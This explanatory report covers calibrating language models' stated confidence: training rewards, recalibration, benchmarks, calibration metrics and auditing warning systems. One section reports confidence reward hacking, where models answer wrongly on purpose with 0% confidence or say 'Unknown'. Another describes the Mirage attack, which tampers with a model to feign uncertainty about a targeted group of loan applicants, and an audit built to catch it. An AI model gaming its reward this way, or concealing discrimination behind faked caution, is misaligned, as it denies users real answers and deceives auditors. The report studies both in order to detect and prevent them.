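Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

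| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar datasets | Calibration error, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA. The model trained only for right answers was no better calibrated than one that always states 100% confidence, which would have a calibration error of 0.37 at that accuracy. Its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

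The error of 0.03 doesn't show that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a model that stated 62% for every answer would have an error near zero. Such a model would have a Brier score of 0.24, and the trained model's was only slightly better, at 0.21. Its AUC was 0.69, so its confidence is only a modest guide to which answers are right. On the unfamiliar datasets, its confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. It also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

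A second model, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, gave a similar result. The calibration reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73%. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Prompting the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

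### Rewards that go wrong

The calibration penalty must not be too large. If a designer doubles it, an honest answer with probability p of being right receives a reward of p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model gets a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking*. With log loss at full weight in place of the squared error, deliberately answering wrongly gets a higher reward whenever p is below about 65%.

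Doubling the penalty when training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model cut accuracy on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy barely changed on one mathematics dataset but fell to almost zero on another. Rewarding only calibration reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

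A reward can also favor caution while still being highest, on average, when the model states its honest probability. Tan and colleagues tested one such reward, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated probability of being right. If the true probability is 50%, stating 70% lowers the average reward by 0.055 compared with stating 50%, while stating 30% lowers it by only 0.032. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so this difference can affect the result. In nearly all their tests, models were less overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence more heavily. However, accuracy on the easier problems of one mathematics dataset was only 33% with this reward, compared with 53% with the ordinary reward, although in theory it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

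Even a well-designed reward can fail because of how the training algorithm uses it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used GRPO to train models to predict chance events, with log loss as the reward. In a simulation with known probabilities, the models learned to state 1%, the lowest value allowed, for every event with a true probability below one half, and 99% for every event with a probability above it. Removing the division reduced the calibration error from 0.24 to 0.002 in the simulation, and from 0.29 to 0.04 when Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene experiments.

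The flagged cases show why the division does this. Suppose a model's attempts cluster around the correct 9.3%. Small differences between the attempts change the log loss much more when a threat proves real than when the case is harmless, so upward pushes on the estimate are strong and downward pushes are weak. Downward pushes are about ten times as common, so the two balance at 9.3%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push about equally strong, so the more common downward pushes outweigh the upward ones and the estimate sinks to 1%. A user with a cost ratio of 10 would then hold on every flagged case.

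If developers know the true outcome of every training case, they can train the model directly on a proper scoring rule, without reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reaches the same optimum with less noise. Reinforcement learning is more useful when developers can see only the result of the action the model chose. For example, sending a message to one department shows whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the result doesn't show which one was.

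### Later training methods

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training because rewarding right answers makes confident answers more common, which raises average confidence even when the model is overconfident and needs to lower it. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best final model, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. It scores the confidence partly against the share of attempts that were right, which is less noisy than a single outcome. DCPO cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error on mathematics from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

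Models that write their confidence as text tend to use only a few numbers. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid this with CREDO, a method that reserves two symbols in the model's vocabulary. The confidence is the probability of the first symbol divided by the combined probability of both. It can take any value between 0 and 1, and the developer can train it directly instead of through a reward. The table shows their results on mathematics. The calibration errors are for models trained only on programming.

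| Method | Calibration error | Usable confidence thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.335 | 21 |
| RLCR | 0.170 | 15 |
| DCPO | 0.205 | 22 |
| CREDO | 0.117 | 372 |

The number of usable thresholds matters in a warning system. A user can't apply a threshold of 9.1% precisely if the model only states 5%, 50% or 95%.

The ranking of the older methods is less certain. Ma and colleagues found DCPO better calibrated than its rivals, but in Fan and colleagues' tests on familiar mathematics problems, RLCR had the lower error (0.159 versus 0.217) and DCPO was more accurate. The main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and questions with checkable answers, so results might differ for larger models or open-ended evidence.

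Other methods change what the model reports. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about several possible answers, which could help them list the possible readings of the evidence and give each a weight.

### Recalibrating a finished model

A developer can also correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. For language models, a common method is *temperature scaling*, which divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by a constant τ. In a choice between two options, this raises the odds to the power 1/τ and keeps the cases in the same order. With τ = 2, a probability of 90% (odds of 9:1) becomes 75% (odds of 3:1).

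Fitting the constant requires past cases with known answers that resemble the cases the model will be used on. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 separate questions from the same dataset. Temperature scaling also requires the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A developer who has only the stated numbers can instead fit a curve to them, for example with isotonic regression.

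Temperature scaling corrects probabilities that are too extreme, but it can't correct a consistent overestimate of threats. If a model puts the flagged cases at 20% when the true figure is 9.3%, a τ of 2 raises the estimate to 33%. Correcting that error requires shifting the odds, as is done to undo rebalancing.

Another option, which takes more compute, is to train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. Damani and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, and the calibration error was 0.07, close to RLCR's 0.03. On the mathematics tests, the second model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. This advantage disappeared on datasets unlike its training data.

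### How accurate is stated confidence now?

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, each model guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that its guess was right to within a year. Life tables put that chance at 9.6% on average, but the models stated 34%. Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated across the whole test, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the others.

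Newer models vary widely. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, mostly because it was overconfident.

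*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models on questions about collections of documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. When Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, its average was about 94%. Those answers were right 95% of the time when it received only the relevant documents and 89% when they were mixed with others. The test had only 41 questions, and its automatic grader sometimes marked right answers wrong, which exaggerates overconfidence. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for every answer, so recalibration could lower its stated confidence but would reveal little about which answers were wrong.

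A model's confidence can be far too high and still help rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate for the 87 in the main analysis was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). It did better on the conjectures it rated at 75% or more, resolving 4 of 17 (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). The selection leaves out any conjectures that the model could have resolved but rated below 50%, so its estimates might look better across a wider range of problems.

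### Does the confidence guide the action?

A model's stated confidence may indicate how ready it is to act on an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide in a later step whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In the four models that did not reason first, the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.68, but usually predicted the later decision much better. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. The non-reasoning models' internal probabilities for their answers predicted correctness better than their stated ratings did, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80.

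Confidence seems to affect what models do. When Kumaran and colleagues strengthened an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, the model abstained less often, and when they weakened it, the model abstained more often. If a model acts on its confidence but that confidence is only loosely related to the truth, agreement between what it says and what it does is weak evidence that either is right.

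Good calibration doesn't guarantee that match either. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pal and colleagues in which well-calibrated confidence did not always lead to consistent actions. In their own experiments, training on probabilities alone did not always improve decisions. It worked better when the model could still see its stated probability as it decided, and Qwen3-8B's losses then fell in all three tasks, which included forecasting hail and assessing patients from clinical notes. Splitting the training between probabilities and decisions improved both, and the gains carried over to cost ratios not used in training.

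### From the number to the user

Even when a model's probability is accurate, the wording of its report can hide that probability from the user. "Possible threat detected" could describe a risk of 2% or 60%, so the user cannot compare the risk with a threshold. "9% likely, worth checking" gives the risk and the recommendation separately, so a user who disagrees with the recommendation can still use the risk estimate.

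People read such phrases very differently. In 1964 Sherman Kent, a senior American intelligence analyst, described how his colleagues had agreed to report a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Words can also make small risks seem large. In a 2004 experiment by Knapp, Raynor and Berry, heart patients who read that constipation was a "common" side effect of a drug put their own chance of it at 34% on average, while those who read that it affected 2.5% of people put it at 8%. The number made the overestimate much smaller but did not remove it. In 2009 Budescu and colleagues found that readers of climate reports took probability phrases to mean values closer to 50% than the official definitions. For example, they took "very unlikely", officially less than 10%, to mean more than 10%. Printing the numbers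 beside the words reduced these misreadings.

A verbal scale can instead hide a risk. Kumaran and colleagues had models rate their confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with each step covering 10 percentage points. A designer who used the same scale for risk would label the flagged cases "No chance", and a user might ignore them even though they justify an alarm at a cost ratio of 10.

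The experiments with readers used leaflets and reports, but people who see a model's warnings every day and find out which ones were correct may learn to interpret its phrases more accurately.

### What happens after a calibrated report

A calibrated probability lets users choose an action according to how they weigh false alarms against missed threats, but it doesn't control how later parts of the system use it. A company might add its own safety margin, or pass the report to a second model that writes the alerts and is instructed never to understate a threat.

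Even a modest safety margin can change the decision. At a cost ratio of 5, the threshold for raising the alarm is 16.7%. The flagged cases have a probability of 9.3%, so the user should not raise the alarm, which loses 500 units. If a later step adds a margin by doubling the odds, the probability becomes 16.9% and the user raises the alarm on every flagged case, which loses 980. Recalibrating the first model would not help, because its estimate was already right. The later step should pass on the original probability.

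## Checking whether stated uncertainty can be trusted

A single outcome can't show whether a warning system was right to give a case a 9.3% risk, because that estimate allows for both a harmless case and a real threat. An auditor can only check how often the threat was real across many cases with similar estimates.

### What outcomes can settle

In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) imagine two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before time began, and rain is certain on those days and no others. Rainfall records look the same in both. Similarly, each of the 1,080 flagged cases may have had a 9.3% risk, or 100 of them may have been certain threats from the start.

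More data of the same kind doesn't remove this difficulty. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies intervals meant to contain a case's true probability 95% of the time, with no assumptions about how risk varies between cases. If no two cases are exactly alike, such intervals have a minimum average width that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. For cases that all have a 9.3% risk, that minimum is 73 percentage points by Barber's formula. Narrower intervals require an assumption, such as that similar cases have similar risks.

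*On Individual Risk* (2014) recommends judging forecasters by comparing their forecasts with outcomes, not by how close they come to an "objective" individual risk. It adds that whether a forecast is valid depends on the information behind it. For a flagged case, 2% is a valid estimate from someone who hasn't looked for the sign, and 9.3% is valid from someone who has.

Outcomes can refute a model, even though they can't confirm the probability it gives a single case. Suppose model A gives every flagged case a 9.3% risk, while model B gives 15% to the 540 that arrive by day and 4% to the 540 that arrive at night. For the daytime cases, A predicts 50 threats and B predicts 81. If 80 prove real, A is wrong about that group. Roth and colleagues prove that whenever two models disagree substantially on many cases, an auditor can find a large group where outcomes refute one of them. Correcting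 that model on the group reduces its squared error, and repeating the process soon makes the two models nearly agree. Both may still be wrong, because the process stops once they no longer disagree substantially.

### Diagrams and scores

A *reliability diagram* plots stated probabilities on the horizontal axis against observed frequencies on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the model overstates the risk. The model that gives the flagged cases a 60% probability has a point below the diagonal, because the observed frequency is 9.3%.

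Expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number. With cases grouped into bins by stated probability, it is

sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |observed rate − average stated probability|.

The Brier score also reflects how well the model separates threats from harmless cases. The table shows both measures for four versions of the warning system, assuming there are enough cases to ignore chance variation. After each version's name, it lists the risks that version assigns to flagged and unflagged cases.

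| Model | Calibration error, a bin for each stated value | Calibration error, ten equal bins | Brier score | Loss on 10,000 cases at a cost ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (9.3%, 1.1%) | 0 | 0 | 0.0190 | 2,980 |
| Base rate only (2%, 2%) | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 4,000 |
| Understated (3%, 1.9%) | 0.014 | under 0.001 | 0.0194 | 4,000 |
| Inflated (60%, 10%) | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.0538 | 9,800 |

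With ten equal bins, the understated model looks almost perfectly calibrated, because both of its estimates fall in the bin from 0% to 10%, where its error on the flagged cases cancels its error on the rest. The Brier score is little more help, because threats are so rare that the first three models' scores differ only in the fourth decimal place. Yet the understated model never raises the alarm at this cost ratio, and its loss is a third higher than the correct model's.

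Using more bins creates the opposite problem, making a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) consider a perfectly calibrated model whose estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If an auditor sorts n cases into K bins, chance alone produces an average squared gap of about K/(6n) between the estimates and the observed rates. With 1,000 cases, the typical gap is 4 percentage points for 10 bins and 13 points for 100 bins. Two calibration errors are therefore hard to compare unless they come from similar numbers of bins and cases.

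Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure of calibration error that doesn't use bins. It sorts the cases by stated probability, takes each case's error (the outcome minus the stated probability), multiplies the errors of neighboring cases and averages the products. Chance errors in neighboring cases are unrelated, so they tend to cancel in the average, while a shared tendency to overstate or understate the risk remains. On four models that classified product reviews, its estimates came closer than binning's to the error measured on 50,000 reviews. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate for every model with finely graded probabilities, because a model could be wrong in a pattern too fine for the sample to reveal.

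*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by measuring something less demanding. Its *cutoff calibration error* is the largest gap between the predicted and actual number of threats, as a share of all cases, across every range of stated probabilities, such as "above 9%". An auditor can estimate it for any model. A small value guarantees that acting on the stated probabilities is nearly as good as acting on any adjusted version that keeps the cases in the same order. The guarantee does not cover odd rules, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

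For rare threats, the guarantee can be too loose to help. At a cost ratio of 20, a cutoff error of 0.02 ensures only that the average loss is within 0.84 units per case of the best achievable, while switching the warning system off loses just 0.40 units per case. The proof requires about 1.3 million cases to measure the cutoff error to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, though fewer would probably be enough in practice. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proposes a measure whose guarantee also covers adjustments that reorder the cases, provided users follow a particular rule for turning probabilities into actions.

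### How many cases an audit needs

Checking one stated probability takes far fewer cases. To measure a rate near p to within d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent cases. For 9.3% and a margin of two percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0844 / 0.0004, or about 810. These must be flagged cases with known outcomes, so about 7,500 cases have to pass through the system first.

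A result between 7.3% and 11.3% is precise enough for many users. It lies below the 16.7% threshold for a user with a cost ratio of 5 and above the 4.8% threshold for a user with a cost ratio of 20. At a cost ratio of 10 the threshold is 9.1%, and it would take more than 100,000 flagged cases to show that the true rate is above this threshold. But a user with that ratio has little reason to run such an audit, because the two actions lead to almost the same loss.

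For rarer threats, the margin of error needs to be proportional to the risk, because a margin of two percentage points either way is too wide for a risk of 0.5%. To measure a small rate to within a fifth of its value, an auditor needs nearly 100 real threats in the sample, however many harmless cases it contains. If one case in 1,000 is a real threat and flagged cases have a 0.5% risk, the auditor needs about 19,000 flagged cases out of a total of 190,000. A system that handles 10,000 cases a year would take 19 years to supply them, and the threats would probably change in the meantime.

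A clean record can also be too short to justify holding. If none of 100 cases proves real, the risk could still be as high as 3%. When missing a threat is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, holding is justified only if the risk is below 1%, and an auditor needs about 300 cases without a threat to show that.

The formula counts independent cases, and many sepsis scores for one patient still give only one outcome. The 64 emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test are closely related, so they are weaker evidence than 64 unrelated ones would be.

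### How a bad model can pass

Rossellini and colleagues point out that the simplest way to pass a calibration test is to give every case the average rate in past data. An auditor should therefore always check discrimination, meaning how well the model separates cases with different outcomes, alongside calibration.

Opposite errors in different groups can also cancel out. Model A's 9.3% is right for the flagged cases overall, but the true rates are 14.8% by day and 3.7% at night. At a cost ratio of 10, its 520 false alarms at night lose 520 units, while holding would lose 200. An overall coverage target hid a similar failure on rare outcomes in Singh and colleagues' tests of conformal prediction.

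*Multicalibration* requires a model's average prediction to match the outcomes in each of many groups chosen in advance. Each group needs its own sample, so checking 20 separate groups to within two percentage points could take 16,000 flagged cases. At 95% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model would fail the check in one of the 20 groups on average, so the auditor should retest a failing group on new cases before concluding that the model is miscalibrated.

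A model can also pass at one site and fail at another because the base rate differs. The auditor therefore needs recent cases from the site where people will use the model, in the proportions in which they occur there.

### When the alarm affects the record

Suppose staff investigate only the flagged cases. Their records show 100 threats among 1,080 cases, which confirms the 9.3%, but nobody knows how many of the other 8,920 were threats. The records would look the same if the system had missed 500 threats instead of 100. A developer who retrained the model on these records would also put the base rate at 9.3% instead of 2%.

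Some missed threats come to light on their own, as when a customer reports a fraudulent payment, but counting only these understates the risk. If half of the 100 missed threats came to light, the risk among unflagged cases would appear to be 0.6% instead of 1.1%.

Investigating a random sample of the unflagged cases fixes this. A 5% sample is 446 cases, with about five threats among them. Each sampled case represents 20, so the auditor estimates about 100 missed threats. With only five found, the 95% range is about 30 to 230, which still rules out 500. The sample increases the number of investigations by 41%.

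Responding to an alarm can also change the outcome. If the response prevents 60 of the 100 threats among the flagged cases, the records show only 40, a rate of 3.7%, and a correct model appears to overstate the risk. If its developer lowers the estimate to match, a user with a cost ratio of 10 stops raising the alarm. All 100 threats then cause harm, and the next audit would find that the model understates the risk.

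Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is by changing the records used to check it. Doctors who receive a sepsis alert may start treatment and enter sepsis in the notes to explain it. If they did this for a tenth of the flagged patients who didn't have sepsis, the recorded rate would be 18.3%, and a model that doubled the true risk would appear well calibrated.

One remedy is to record the model's estimates for a while without showing them to anyone, so that the outcomes reflect ordinary care without the alarms. Once a system is in use, its operators can withhold a few alarms at random, though this is hard to justify when a missed threat could kill someone. Tests done before anyone responds, such as a blood sample taken at the time of the alarm, can also help when they show whether the threat was already present.

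### Predicted and incurred costs

A user may care less about a model's probabilities than about the losses that follow from acting on them. A model has *decision calibration* if the loss it predicts for its recommended actions matches the loss users incur. At a cost ratio of 5, the inflated model raises the alarm only on the flagged cases. Its probabilities imply 432 false alarms and 892 misses, for a loss of 4,892 units, but the actual loss is 1,480 units.

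The auditor should look at the incurred loss as well as the gap between predicted and incurred loss, because the base-rate model also predicts its losses correctly. At a cost ratio of 20, it predicts and incurs a loss of 4,000 units, while the correct model incurs 2,980.

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares two sets of European weather forecasts for 2021, one from the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and one from ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. In one task, a simulated farmer uses the forecasts to decide whether to pay for frost protection. At 15 days ahead, the two systems scored about the same on standard measures. But using the machine-learning forecasts lowered the farmer's costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, and raised them by up to 11% for frost-sensitive crops.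 The better forecast for the farmer therefore depended on the crop, which the standard scores did not show.

In a second task, about protecting people from heat, the machine-learning model again did better at the more extreme temperatures. The two systems differed little in a third task, about committing to supply a certain amount of wind power. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that deciding how much to commit depends on the whole range of wind speeds, so general accuracy is a better guide to it. They invented the cost functions because they found no published ones.

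Their figures for the gap between predicted and incurred costs are less reliable than their figures for the costs themselves. They calculated the gap for each forecast separately and then averaged the absolute values, which favors false certainty. For flagged cases at a cost ratio of 5, an accurate estimate of 9.3% has an average gap of 0.84 units, while a false estimate of 0% has an average gap of only 0.46. If they had averaged the predicted and incurred costs before comparing them, the accurate estimate would have had no gap.

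An auditor often doesn't know the cost ratio, or has to serve users with different ones. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain that the Brier score in effect averages the loss with equal weight over every threshold from 0% to 100%. Many of those thresholds are ones that no user would choose, so the paper's *bounded* version covers only a plausible range. It moves any stated probability outside the range to the nearest end, calculates the squared error, and subtracts the error that a perfect forecast would have after the same adjustment.

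The researchers tested this on four models of breast cancer risk. Guidelines disagree about when to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, with risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But it scored best within the disputed range of thresholds, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

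By the same formula, treating every woman would score about 0.0006, which is also higher than the other three models' scores. Those models probably underestimated the risk for these women, so much of the fourth model's advantage may have come from higher estimates instead of better ranking. Its AUC was lower than that of two of the others.

Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found proper scoring rules in fewer than 15% of them. Accuracy, which weights misses and false alarms equally, was the most common measure at two of the three conferences.

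### A provider that fakes uncertainty

The errors discussed so far have been unintentional, but a provider may also have a reason to make its model look unsure. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender lowers the model's confidence for that group so that the system abstains and sends them to a slow, demanding review, and regulators mistake the discrimination for caution.

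Researchers built an attack called Mirage that makes a model underconfident about a targeted group. It trains the model as usual on most cases, but for the targeted group it lowers the probability assigned to the right answer to a set level just above chance, so the model still favors that answer. In a test on loan data, the targets were applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The attack aimed for 60% confidence on these applicants, but the model's accuracy for them stayed at about 94%, so an audit of accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

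A calibration test can expose the attack, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. But the overall calibration error is a poor way to detect it. The targeted group was only 2% of the loan data, so the attack raised this error from 0.009 to just 0.029. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall error of 0.01 to 0.03, and the attacked model would pass at the upper end of that range. The error was 0.114 in the bin that the attack targeted, so their method, Confidential Guardian, tests each bin separately.

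The auditor also needs to know that the scores are genuine. A provider could run an honest model for the audit and a different one for customers, or simply invent the scores, and it may refuse to hand over a valuable model for inspection. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing the information. In Confidential Guardian, it works as follows:

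1. The provider commits to a model, which fixes the model's contents without showing them.
2. It runs the model on a reference set of cases with known answers and proves that each score came from the committed model.
3. It proves that it put each case in the right bin and added up the confidence and accuracy correctly.
4. It proves whether every bin's error is below a tolerance set in public. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

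The proof takes 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about six minutes for 810 cases. It takes 333 seconds per case for a much larger model that estimates age from photographs, or about three days for the same number of cases.

A pass shows that the committed model is calibrated to within the tolerance on the reference data. The attack can go undetected if the data contain few of the targeted applicants. In the experiments, detection weakened as the researchers removed such cases. A provider that knows how the test works might also make the model overconfident about other cases in the same bin, so that the errors cancel. Testing suspect groups separately would prevent this if each group is large enough, but with 100 cases in a bin, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 10 points.

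Failing a calibration test doesn't prove bad intent, because the method assumes that the model was well calibrated before any tampering, and many models are poorly calibrated without it. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate. A calibration test also doesn't cover the rule for abstaining. A lender with perfectly calibrated probabilities could still send every applicant below 99% confidence to review, and an auditor would have to challenge that threshold directly.

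### Finding the source of excess alarms

Suppose a warning system raises the alarm on all 10,000 cases, and its users consider a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. They should get alarms only on the 1,080 flagged cases. To find the fault, the auditor needs a record of the model's original probability, the number later compared with the threshold, the action and the exact message. If the first two differ, a later step has added a safety margin.

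The auditor first compares the original probabilities with outcomes, separately for flagged and other cases. If the probabilities are too high, the pattern of the error helps explain why. The model trained on balanced data states 83% for flagged cases and 36% for the others, and in both groups its stated odds are 49 times the observed odds. A constant factor like this points to a wrong base rate or a weighted training loss, and the auditor should be able to tell which from the training records. The inflated model states 60% and 10%, and its factors are about 15 and 10, so a shift in the base rate can't be the whole explanation. The auditor needs a good number of real threats in both groups to tell the two patterns apart.

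| Finding | Likely source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stated odds are too high by the same factor in every group | Base rate or class weights | Divide the odds by that factor |
| Stated odds are too high by different factors | The model's reading of the evidence | Recalibrate, or retrain if the ranking is poor |
| Probabilities are right, but alarms start below the users' threshold | Threshold | Reset it from the users' cost ratio |
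| Probabilities and actions are right, but readers infer a higher risk | Wording | State the probability and the reason for the alarm |

If the probabilities are right, the auditor checks the threshold next. A system that raises the alarm on cases with a 1.1% risk implies a cost ratio of at least 88. When decisions are less consistent, the auditor can estimate the implied ratio from a sample of them. The users then have to say whether they accept the ratio.

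The auditor should test the wording by showing some users the message without its number and asking what probability they think it means. If users take "likely threat" to mean 60% when the probability is 9.3%, the wording is misleading, even if every alarm is justified.

The order of these checks matters because a threshold is hard to judge when the probabilities are wrong. With a balanced model, an auditor who looked only at the 50% threshold might lower it and cause even more false alarms. An auditor who corrects the probabilities must also reset that threshold, or the alarm would never sound. After each repair, the auditor should therefore rerun the whole system on new cases and investigate a random sample of those for which it raises no alarm.
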